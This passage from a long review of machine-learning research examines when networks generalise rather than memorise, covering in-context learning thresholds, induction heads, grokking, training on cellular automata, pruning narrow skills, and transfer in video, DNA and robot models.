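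The network may also have stored all the training tasks imprecisely, which would help it with tasks that lie between them. The researchers blurred the stored tasks in the memorising formula and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. The threshold also rose only in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 tasks with 8 dimensions to 2^16 with 32. A grid with three values per dimension has about 6,600 points in 8 dimensions and nearly 2,000 trillion in 32, so the training tasks could not have covered the space of possible tasks.

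### Why larger networks needed more tasks

The larger network, which had eight layers, needed about eight times as many tasks to cross the threshold as the smaller one, which had four layers and was half as wide. This should surprise anyone who expects generality to come from size alone. Making the small network either deeper or wider raised its threshold, but making the large network wider made no difference, so the effect seems to level off.

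The larger network probably has a higher threshold because it has more room to memorise. With 8,192 training tasks, for example, the small network was above its threshold and the large one was below its own. Below the threshold, adding data helped only if it included new tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the network's predictions worse.

Kirsch and colleagues, by contrast, found general learning only when both the network and the number of tasks were large. The two findings are compatible if a network needs a minimum size to carry out any method of learning, and capacity beyond that makes memorising easier. Both networks in the regression experiment may have been above that minimum.

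### Induction heads

These experiments show what a network does with its examples but not how it does it. The best-known mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It works with another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions an invented person called Velda Korr and later contains "Velda" again. The earlier head has added to each token some information about the token before it, so "Korr" carries information about "Velda". At the second "Velda", the induction head uses this information to find "Korr" and copies it as the prediction. The weights contain only the procedure, so it works for names that never appeared in training. Baherwani and colleagues found two heads with these roles in the repeated-digit task.

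With a looser version of the procedure, the network can classify a new item by finding the labelled example that most resembles it and copying that example's label. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies a classification problem in which the best strategy for new items has this form. Copying could also explain why the transformer trained by Kirsch and colleagues scored 100% on a set of ten random images with random labels. After 99 examples, it had almost certainly seen the test image already and only had to repeat the label. Linear regression takes more than copying, because the correct output usually does not appear in the input.

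A feedback loop may explain why such mechanisms appear suddenly. Zucchet and colleagues (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, found that attention cannot focus on the right token until other weights have learned to use it, but those weights learn slowly until attention is focused. Progress is therefore slow at first and then accelerates, as in Nam and colleagues' solvable model. If the relevant token appears n times in the input, the initial plateau is n times shorter.

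Larger language models seem to have a more abstract version of this mechanism. In experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025), which the same survey describes, models had to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with unfamiliar tokens. Some heads in the early layers represented each token by its role in the pattern, heads in the middle layers continued the sequence of roles, and later heads turned the predicted role back into a token. The middle-layer heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues found the mechanism in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families, but not reliably in four versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion. The mechanism may therefore require a minimum model size, although GPT-2 is also older and was trained on much less text.

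### How in-context learning can fade

Other networks have also turned back towards memorising, as the small regression network did. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where the network could get the right answer either from the examples in the input or from what it had stored in its weights. The networks first learned to use the examples, which is called in-context learning, but later came to rely on stored answers instead, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. A developer who watched only the loss would have thought the network was still improving, although it was losing the ability to learn from new examples.

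*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the change inside a small network. According to Berti and colleagues, the network ended up with a hybrid strategy in which it had memorised which label went with which item but still located that label in the input and copied it. This strategy and in-context learning used the same copying heads in the second layer. Only the first-layer heads changed, from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. In-context learning could emerge quickly because the network was already developing the copying heads for its final strategy, and it faded because the first-layer heads could not support both strategies. It persisted when the researchers used exactly the same version of an item in the example and in the question.

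A real language model can also lose its ability to learn in context. In experiments described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque and other languages. They measured in-context learning with tasks that involved no natural language, such as picking the largest number in a list. The model lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps when the new text contained no English, but kept more than 94% of it when 20% of the text was English. Both versions predicted Basque text about equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The abrupt change in training data probably caused the loss, rather than slow competition between strategies.

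### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both the effect of task diversity and the fading with one formula. They treat a network's prediction as a mixture of the predictions of a memorising strategy and a generalising one. The share of the memorising strategy is 1/(1 + exp(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. C penalises the memorising strategy for its extra complexity, since it has to store every task. The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its computer code and data and measuring the size of the resulting file. They set the constants α and γ, and a third inside C, by fitting the formula to the networks' predictions.

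Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates, η is negative, and the network generalises. As N grows, the first term catches up, and memorising takes over when η passes zero, at

N* = (C/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks increases C because there is more to store. It also reduces ΔL, because a large enough set of known tasks resembles the whole range of possible ones. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling C/ΔL would delay it fourfold.

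The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification and guessing the colours of balls in an urn, in 72 combinations of settings. The predicted share of memorising correlated with the measured share at 0.98 or higher in all three problems. The formula has only three fitted constants, which is few for so many results, but the researchers had to adjust the complexity estimate by hand in three of the classification settings. Networks with wider layers had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more, which is consistent with Raventós and colleagues' experiment, where the larger network had a higher threshold.

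The formula also leads to a disagreement about the threshold. According to Raventós and colleagues, a network with enough tasks only gets closer to ridge regression as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising formula, but approached the memorising formula faster. For example, a network's distance from ridge regression might fall from 4 to 3 while its distance from the memorising formula falls from 8 to 5. If the two formulas are 6 units apart, the network has moved from 0.17 to 0.33 on Wurgaft and colleagues' relative scale, where 0 means pure generalising and 1 means pure memorising.

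Both descriptions of such a network are accurate. Its error on new tasks depends on its distance from ridge regression, so it is still improving for anyone who uses it. Wurgaft and colleagues think it will probably turn back towards memorising eventually, but their runs lasted only 100,000 steps, and they accept that with enough tasks this might never happen. If they are right about the general pattern, the number of tasks needed for a network to generalise rises as training continues, so a network that generalises at first can end up memorising. The change would then be a rapid crossover rather than a phase transition at a fixed critical number of tasks.

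### Are emergent abilities in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that in-context learning might account for many of the apparently separate abilities of language models, because the models train on an enormous variety of text. Most of the graphs from Wei and colleagues showed performance on prompts with worked examples, and a model that can learn from examples will improve on many tasks without having a special ability for each. When Lu and colleagues tested models without examples, the models clearly succeeded on only two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the other tested grammar with nonsense words, which takes knowledge of language but no reasoning.

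Many later models succeed without examples, but they have had instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions. Lu and colleagues think this improves performance without creating a genuine ability to reason. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested a related prediction in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Across tasks, the tuned models' performance without examples was significantly correlated with the original models' performance with examples. They conclude that the original training data limit what a tuned model can do, just as they limit the original model. They stress that models still extrapolate from what they have seen and do not only recall text.

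The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if some tasks are harder than others for any model, scores will correlate even when two models solve the tasks in different ways. The researchers report that their conclusion holds when they account for the complexity of the prompts and the tasks used in tuning, but these controls don't remove differences in difficulty. All the models they started from date from 2023.

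In reply, Berti and colleagues point to the scores of newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on the GSM8K maths problems and OpenAI o3's 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, though later models have surpassed both. These scores show that the models' abilities are substantial, but not where those abilities come from. After learning to predict text, both models had further training, which for o3 included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A direct reply would require repeating the original experiment, without worked examples, on recent models that have had no such training.

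Experiments with misleading labels are more informative. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, deliberately mislabelled the examples in the prompt, as if marking every favourable review "negative". Small models kept to the labels' usual meanings, but large models could follow the examples, so they were doing more than recognising a familiar task. However, a task with swapped labels is only slightly new. Instruction tuning made models worse at following the swapped labels, which suggests that tuning changes how they use examples as well as how well they follow instructions.

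If Lu and colleagues are right, there are fewer separate jumps to explain, but the remaining one matters more for generality, because learning a new task from a few examples is part of what distinguishes a general system from a collection of narrow ones. Their argument would count against the idea that each listed ability emerges separately, but it would leave open whether the ability to learn from examples arose suddenly.

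### New tasks from the same family

The new tasks in both laboratory experiments closely resemble the old ones. Every test by Kirsch and colleagues, including those with photographs, involved sorting images into ten classes using labelled examples. In the regression experiment, every output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the new weights came from the same distribution as the old ones. When Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a different distribution, the network learned the best method for that distribution instead. A network that behaves like ridge regression would fit a straight line to points on a curve, however many examples it saw. Neither group tested whether a network trained on one kind of problem could learn another, such as a regression network learning to classify digits.

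Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them. Researchers therefore cannot say whether a given language model is above or below a threshold like the one for regression. When a model learns an unfamiliar task from a prompt, researchers often cannot tell whether it belongs to a new family of tasks or to one the model already knows.

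## Complexity in the training data and in the network

Adding tasks to the training data increases both the size and the complexity of the data, so complexity, rather than size, might be the control variable behind a change towards generality. However, researchers use "complexity" for several quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

The parameter count measures a network's size and stays the same throughout training, whatever the network learns. Description length measures how compressible the network is. If all the weights in a 200,000-weight network were 0.5, one line of code could reproduce them, but describing random weights would require listing them all. The strictest version of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No general method can calculate it, so researchers use the size of a compressed file as an upper limit.

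The complexity of the data's source is separate from both. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression reduced a collection of computer code to 32% of its original size, but web text only to 60–70%. By this measure, web text has the more complex source, regardless of which network learns from it.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables and described a delayed form of learning they called grokking. A network would soon get every training example right while doing badly on examples it had not seen. After many more training steps on the same examples, it suddenly began to get the unseen ones right too.

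Modular addition is the best-studied case. It works like a clock. With a modulus of 113, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A network trained on a fifth of them can memorise about 2,550 answers, but those answers do not help it with the other sums.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solves the problem after grokking. The network treats numbers as angles. For a few whole numbers k, it converts each input a into the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, which give a position on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as the modulus does. The network combines the inputs a and b using identities such as

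cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

added up over the chosen values of k. For every k, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. But each k has different near misses, so the total clearly separates the correct answer from the rest.

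Nanda and colleagues also found that this circuit developed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

The network remains narrow after grokking. It can complete any sum with a modulus of 113, but it cannot multiply, or add with a modulus of 97, without further training.

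### Networks that become simpler

A rough calculation shows why grokking should shorten a network's description. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to record, so memorising 2,550 answers takes at least 17,000 bits. The rule for modular addition fits in a line of code and covers all 12,769 sums. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tested whether networks become simpler when they grok, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113.

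Compressing the weights directly reveals almost nothing, because they contain a lot of random detail left over from the starting values and the training process. The researchers therefore removed detail the network did not need. They replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations where this saved space, rounded the numbers, and checked that the loss on the training data changed by less than a fixed amount. They then compressed the result and searched for the settings that gave the smallest file. The final files were between a thirtieth and a fortieth of the size of those produced by simpler methods.

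In networks that grokked, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved. Networks trained without regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage complicated solutions) also memorised their training examples, but they stayed complex and never generalised. The transition was therefore towards a simpler solution with the same number of weights.

The regularisation makes this result less surprising. In their main experiment, DeMoss and colleagues penalised networks whose weight matrices lacked a simple approximation. Their measure of complexity relies on the same kind of approximation, so the penalty should eventually reduce it. The timing of the fall is more informative, because the penalty does not require it to coincide with better answers on unseen examples. A cruder measure, based on rounding alone, did not show the rise and fall on addition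 and subtraction in networks regularised only by weight decay.

Low complexity also did not guarantee good performance. The researchers used a mathematical bound which states that, with probability 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity and n is the number of training examples. With about 2,550 examples, the bound is informative only for a network that compresses to a few thousand bits, and none of the networks came close enough.

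DeMoss and colleagues call the change a complexity phase transition. They used one modulus and networks of one or two layers, so they did not show that the change becomes sharper in larger systems. The link with simplicity may extend beyond neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in other kinds of learning system and proposes a mechanism that relies on a complexity penalty, but does not claim that every case needs one. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) measures a network's complexity differently, as the smallest number of linear functions that can reproduce what the network does.

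In grokking, networks memorise first and generalise later, the reverse of the order that Wurgaft and colleagues studied. The order may differ because memorising lowered the training loss in their experiments, whereas in modular addition both solutions get every training example right, so the penalty on complexity can determine which one the network learns. Longer training can therefore move a network towards either memorising or generalising.

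### Word statistics in a small language model

Unlike modular addition, ordinary text does not follow one exact rule. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for an abrupt change in a 3.6-million-parameter model as it learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They generated text at intervals during training and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply. The loss curve stayed smooth, and the pattern appeared in all five training runs.

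Hong and Hong divided the text into blocks of 21 words and counted the correct words in each block. Their main order parameter was the variance of this count divided by its mean. This ratio is 1 for rare, independent events and lower for more regular ones. It started near 1 for correct words and then fell, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this as a reorganisation resembling a phase transition.

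A rising share of correct words would produce much of this pattern by itself. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a block has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The rising share does not explain the brief reversal in the ratio that the researchers saw during the transition.

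They present their measures as a way around the objection that exact scoring creates jumps. But a word still counts as correct only if all its letters fit, which is a form of exact scoring. The change in word length is real, and anyone reading the output would notice it. Their results don't establish that it is a phase transition, because they trained only one size of model on one text and, as they acknowledge, have not tested how the change depends on size.

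### Training on cellular automata

The grokking experiments measure the complexity of a network while its data stay the same. Cellular automata let researchers vary the complexity of the data instead. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a new state to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules soon make every cell the same, some lead to a repeating cycle, some produce patterns that look random, and a few produce complex structures.

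In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of a GPT-2 model, each on data from a single rule. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks. In an easy reasoning task, squares changed colour in a fixed order. In a hard one, shapes also rotated and moved. The other tasks were to predict strong chess players' moves and to find the best moves in Nim, a game in which players remove objects from heaps.

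The researchers measured the complexity of each rule's output by how many distinct sequences it contained, then compared this with performance.

| Task | Measure of performance | Correlation with complexity | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 | 54% |
| Hard reasoning | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 | 15% |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 19% |
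| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 | 40% |

Networks trained on uniform or repetitive patterns did worse on average than those trained on random-looking or complex ones. Networks trained on some random-looking rules, including rules 105, 146 and 150, also did poorly on hard reasoning and chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, where the data are hard but still possible to predict.

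The evidence that simple data are a poor preparation is much stronger than the evidence for the sweet spot. All four correlations are positive, and the decline at high complexity is the researchers' qualitative reading of a few weak results. Those results may be weak because the rules themselves were hard for the networks to learn, rather than because they were too complex. Rule 150 turns a cell on if an odd number of the three cells are on, and rule 105 does the reverse. Both are parity problems, like the subtasks that Michaud and colleagues used.

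The amount of training is another possible confounder. Each network trained until it stopped improving, and in separate experiments more complex data took longer to learn. Networks given more complex data may therefore have trained for longer, which could explain part of their advantage.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks learn to use the past when they are trained on complex data. Although the current row is enough to predict the next one, networks trained on more complex data paid more attention to earlier rows, with a correlation of 0.66. When the researchers shuffled the rows in the training data, networks learned the easy reasoning task more slowly. This shows that the order of the rows matters, but the researchers did not test whether blocking attention to earlier rows removes the benefit.

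Every elementary rule fits in eight bits, so even chaotic output has a short description, although an ordinary compression program cannot find it. A better measure of complexity would distinguish useful structure from disorder. Finzi and colleagues propose one in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). They define "epiplexity" as the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It excludes content that looks random to such a learner, including the output of chaotic systems. They report that estimates of epiplexity track performance on later tasks.

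### Synthetic patterns before ordinary text

Zhang and colleagues trained each network on one rule, which it could store in its weights. In Lee and colleagues' study, almost every training sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence. Their automata were 12-by-12 grids of cells, each cell with ten possible states, and each rule was a small network with random weights. After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models trained as usual on ordinary text, computer code or mathematics.

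Models with up to 3 billion parameters that trained on the patterns first ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 4–6% lower in the main comparisons than models that started directly on text. They also reached the same loss up to 1.6 times faster. Training first on the patterns even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The patterns made up less than 0.2% of the largest model's training, which included 98 billion tokens of text.

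The effect on reasoning was smaller and less consistent. On the GSM8K maths problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a selection of BIG-Bench tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Scores on a code-writing test did not improve significantly. The benefit may also depend on the model's size and the text. On one collection of web text, the benefit fell from 8.6% for a model with 400 million parameters to 5.8% for one with 3 billion. On another, it rose from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion.

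The best level of complexity differed between web text and computer code. Lee and colleagues grouped the patterns by how far a standard program could compress them. For web text, the most complex group worked best, with patterns that compressed to no less than half their original size. For code, the best patterns compressed to 30–40% of their original size, close to the figure for code itself. This supports matching the patterns to the later task rather than aiming for a universal edge of chaos. Because the most complex group worked best for web text, that experiment did not find a level at which complexity becomes harmful.

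Much of what transferred was in the attention layers. Resetting them to random values after the early training did more damage than resetting any other part. Before training on any text, the models also had 22 times as many heads that matched repeated sequences as models with random weights. This matching is one component of an induction head. Training a model to infer new rules may therefore give it general mechanisms for using its input. The models still needed billions of tokens of text to learn language, and the researchers did not show a threshold at which the benefit appeared.

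Lee and colleagues describe two related studies from 2025. Bloem found that training on the output of randomly initialised networks can speed up later learning. Shinnick and colleagues reported that abstract sequences and formal languages helped models learn skills such as recalling information from long inputs.

### Simulating an excess of complexity

Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* that AI systems might plateau or become unstable beyond some critical level of complexity, much as excessive activity in the brain can cause a seizure. They explored the idea with a computer simulation of up to 20 benchmarks.

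The simulation represents each benchmark score as a number between 0 and 1, and the system's complexity as the average of those scores. It contains no neural network and no tasks. The scores start at random values between 0 and 0.7 and tend to rise at each step. Once the average passes 0.8, the program instead adds random changes that average zero. The scores then stop improving systematically and fluctuate more, because the program is written to produce this change. The researchers state that they chose the 0.8 threshold arbitrarily.

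Susnjak and colleagues also built a detector that looks for a change in how much the scores vary. In new simulations, it recognised the change within ten steps 63% of the time with two benchmarks and 96% of the time with 20. A developer might use something similar to monitor a real system, but the detector's success does not make it more likely that real systems have such a threshold. In a version published in 2026, they compared the detector with two established methods, still using simulated transitions, and linked the idea to the uneven abilities of language models.

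In 2024, Susnjak and colleagues thought that language models of the time would probably plateau before reaching a critical level, partly because they doubted that the models could reason or plan. Scores have kept rising since then, which is evidence against an early plateau but does not rule out a later one.

The weakest assumption is that a system with higher scores must be more complex. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained on modular arithmetic became simpler as their accuracy on unseen examples improved. Training can give erratic results, but larger networks succeeded more reliably than smaller ones in repeated runs by Zhao, Qin and colleagues.

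## What narrow training and broad training each produce

Lee and colleagues found that training on abstract patterns can help a model learn text later. A network may even be unable to learn some narrow skills without other training. If so, a developer who wants a strong narrow system may have to build a broader one first.

### Narrow skills that need broader data

The best AI systems for mathematics or programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines when such breadth is necessary by extending the parity problem that Michaud had used to test the quantization model. Each subtask is still to determine whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, but subtasks can now be combined. Four simple subtasks each covered four of 64 bits, without overlap, and a composite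 task covered all 16 of those bits.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks, and 27 of them learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. Composite examples made up only a fifth of the mixture, so the networks trained on the composite task alone failed despite seeing about five times as many examples of it.

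The likely reason is that a network that has found only some of the bits can predict the answer no better than by guessing, so a network trained on the composite task alone has to find all 16 at once. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The simple subtasks let a network find four bits at a time, and the composite task then only requires the parity of the four results. Networks with two hidden layers can work in these two stages. They learned faster than networks with one hidden layer, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40 against 19). But the mixture also helped the single-layer networks, so working in stages cannot be the whole explanation.

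Every task in the mixture was a component of the composite task. The experiment therefore shows that a network may need to train on the prerequisites of a skill, which is a much weaker claim than saying it needs general knowledge. A programming model may need some logic and English, but the experiment gives no reason to think it needs Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

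### Cutting a skill out of a broad network

If a skill needs breadth only during training, a developer could train a broad network and then prune it, deleting the parts that the narrow job does not use. Pruning is easiest when each skill has its own neurons.

Small networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks often used some of the same neurons for both. Michaud and colleagues deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family, then briefly retrained the network on that family. Even when they pruned as much as they could, the network often kept some ability at the other family, though this varied with the random seed. The skills separated more cleanly when they first trained the network on the family they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. They could then delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not return.

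Pruning also worked well on more natural problems. The researchers pruned a large network that recognized all ten handwritten digits to make a small one that recognized only the even digits. The pruned network reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and fewer training examples than a small network trained from scratch or one trained to imitate the large network's outputs. For Python code, they pruned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and retrained what was left, which again took less data than the alternatives.

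These comparisons don't count the resources used to train the general model, so they are mainly useful to developers who already have one. The researchers also did not test what else the pruned language models could do. After retraining, models pruned at random did about as well as models pruned of the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons.

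The researchers relate this to what makes a model general. If a general model consists of many task-specific circuits, developers should be able to extract the ones they need. If it relies on a single algorithm, an equally strong narrow system may be much harder to build. Finding that two tasks share neurons does not show which account is right, because the network might use one method for both tasks or store two unrelated methods in the same neurons.

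### A contest specialist and its successor

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised system with a more general one in programming contests. OpenAI had trained o1, a language model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for success. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI built a specialised version, o1-ioi, by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and adding a hand-made contest strategy. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

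OpenAI's later model o3 had no such strategy. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests.

| System | IOI 2024 score, with 50 submissions per problem | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | not reported | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, without the contest strategy | 156 (random choice of programs) | 1807 |
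| o1-ioi, with the contest strategy | 213 | 2214 |
| o3 | 395.64 | 2724 |

The maximum IOI score was 600, and a gold medal took about 360. The specialist reached 362.14 only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

According to OpenAI, o3 had developed its own ways of checking its work, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning and fresher training data than o1-ioi, and OpenAI tested it after the contest, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. o3's training data ended before the contest, and OpenAI searched the data for the test problems and found none. The result shows that a stronger general model can outperform a specialist built on an older one, but not that breadth caused the improvement.

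Specialisation helped whenever the underlying model stayed the same. Extra training on programming added 134 points to o1's Codeforces rating, and the contest strategy added another 407. Developers still specialise their systems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and procedure built specifically for IOI 2026.

### Video models on visual tasks

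Both o1-ioi and o3 started as language models with broad training. A system that learned from one kind of data and could then do something different would be stronger evidence that narrow training can produce breadth. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, looked for this in Google's Veo 3, which generates a short video from an image and a written instruction. In one test, they gave it a picture of a maze and asked for a video of a red circle moving to the exit.

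The researchers tried 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and judged the results themselves. They measured seven tasks more carefully. The scores below are for the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 2 | Veo 3 | Another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a 5×5 maze | 14% | 78% | |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | about chance | 93% | |
| Marking out separate objects (maximum 1) | | 0.74 | 0.73 (a general image editor) |
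| Tracing edges (maximum 1) | | 0.77 | 0.90 (a specialised system) |

Veo 3 also completed visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but it did worse than guessing when the change was a reflection or rotation.

The range of tasks is impressive, but a best-of-ten score overstates how reliably the model performs them. If Veo 3 solved each maze on one attempt in seven, it would solve about 78% of them within ten attempts. The score for marking out objects also comes from the best frame of the best video, which a user could not pick out without knowing the answer. Veo 3 improved greatly on Veo 2, but Google released the two models within about half a year of each other and they may differ in many ways, so we cannot attribute the improvement to a control variable such as size.

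Wiedemer and colleagues call the tasks untrained because developers do not explicitly train video models for them. They base this on how such models learn, not on a search of the training videos. One result hints that those videos affected performance. Veo 3 scored higher at marking out objects when it had to put them on a green background (0.74) than on a white one (0.66), possibly because so much footage uses green screens.

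A language model also rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in the test. The researchers gave the mazes, the symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation problem to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve them from the image alone. This makes it more likely that Veo 3 solved those tasks itself.

Medical scans look different from ordinary video, but *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes a study in which video generators outlined anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later images.

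### Learning rules from examples written in DNA

A model trained only on DNA is a better test, because its training data contain no instructions, puzzles or explanations. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Evo2, which predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, can learn in context as language models do.

The researchers used 100 rules for changing a string of eight bits, such as reversing it or flipping every bit. They showed the model up to 128 examples of a rule, then had it apply the rule to a new string. For Evo2, two randomly chosen DNA letters stood for 0 and 1. For comparison, they gave the same problems to Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, with two random digits in place of the bits.

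With 128 examples, the 7- and 40-billion-parameter versions of Evo2 both got more than 40% of the answers right, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 got about 35%. The models' accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the examples did worse and did not improve with more examples, so the models must have used the string they were asked to change.

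The networks in Kirsch and colleagues' experiment had trained on sequences of labelled examples, whereas Evo2 had trained only on natural DNA. Evo2 is also unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the letters were random. Its training probably involved some of the operations, though, because genomes contain many repeated sequences. Evo2 did best on rules that involved copying or small local changes.

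Comparisons on single rules are unreliable because each model had only eight attempts at each rule. When the rule was to copy a string unchanged, Evo2 succeeded five times and Qwen3 once. But Qwen3 copies strings easily when the examples have a familiar layout with arrows and line breaks, so its score partly reflects the unfamiliar format.

Evo2 improved markedly from 1 to 7 billion parameters, then hardly at all from 7 to 40 billion. Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and the 7-billion model had also trained on more than twice as much DNA as the smallest, so size alone may not explain its improvement. Evo2 had gained a limited ability to learn new rules, but this fell short of generality, and even the largest model failed on more than half of these short problems.

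### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

A program that controls one robot often fails on another with a slightly different gripper or camera. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Even when developers train such a model on many robots, it usually needs further training for each new robot.

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe each movement in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", while a smaller attached network produced the movement. The paper tested the system on three robots that were not in the training data, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks per robot. It succeeded in over half of attempts on average, about twice the rate of the strongest rival, and the publicly released models tested all failed completely. All three robots had a single arm, and one was a common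 type of arm with a new gripper and camera position.

The strongest rival models had the same design and training data and differed only in how they represented movements, so the extra transfer came from the representation, not from greater scale. Size also helped only with the right representation. As the main network grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, prediction errors kept falling for the model that used words, while one rival's errors levelled off and then rose.

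Transfer can also come from hiding the difference between robots. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) masked the gripper in images from the robot's wrist camera. A model trained with one gripper then worked with another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand.

Videos of people are easier to collect than robot data, but human hands look and move differently from a robot's. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested four tasks, adding three to five hours of human video of each one to robot data for similar tasks. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53% to 63%. Accuracy at sorting eggs by colour rose from 57% to 78%. Without the human video, the robot had placed the eggs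 more or less at random.

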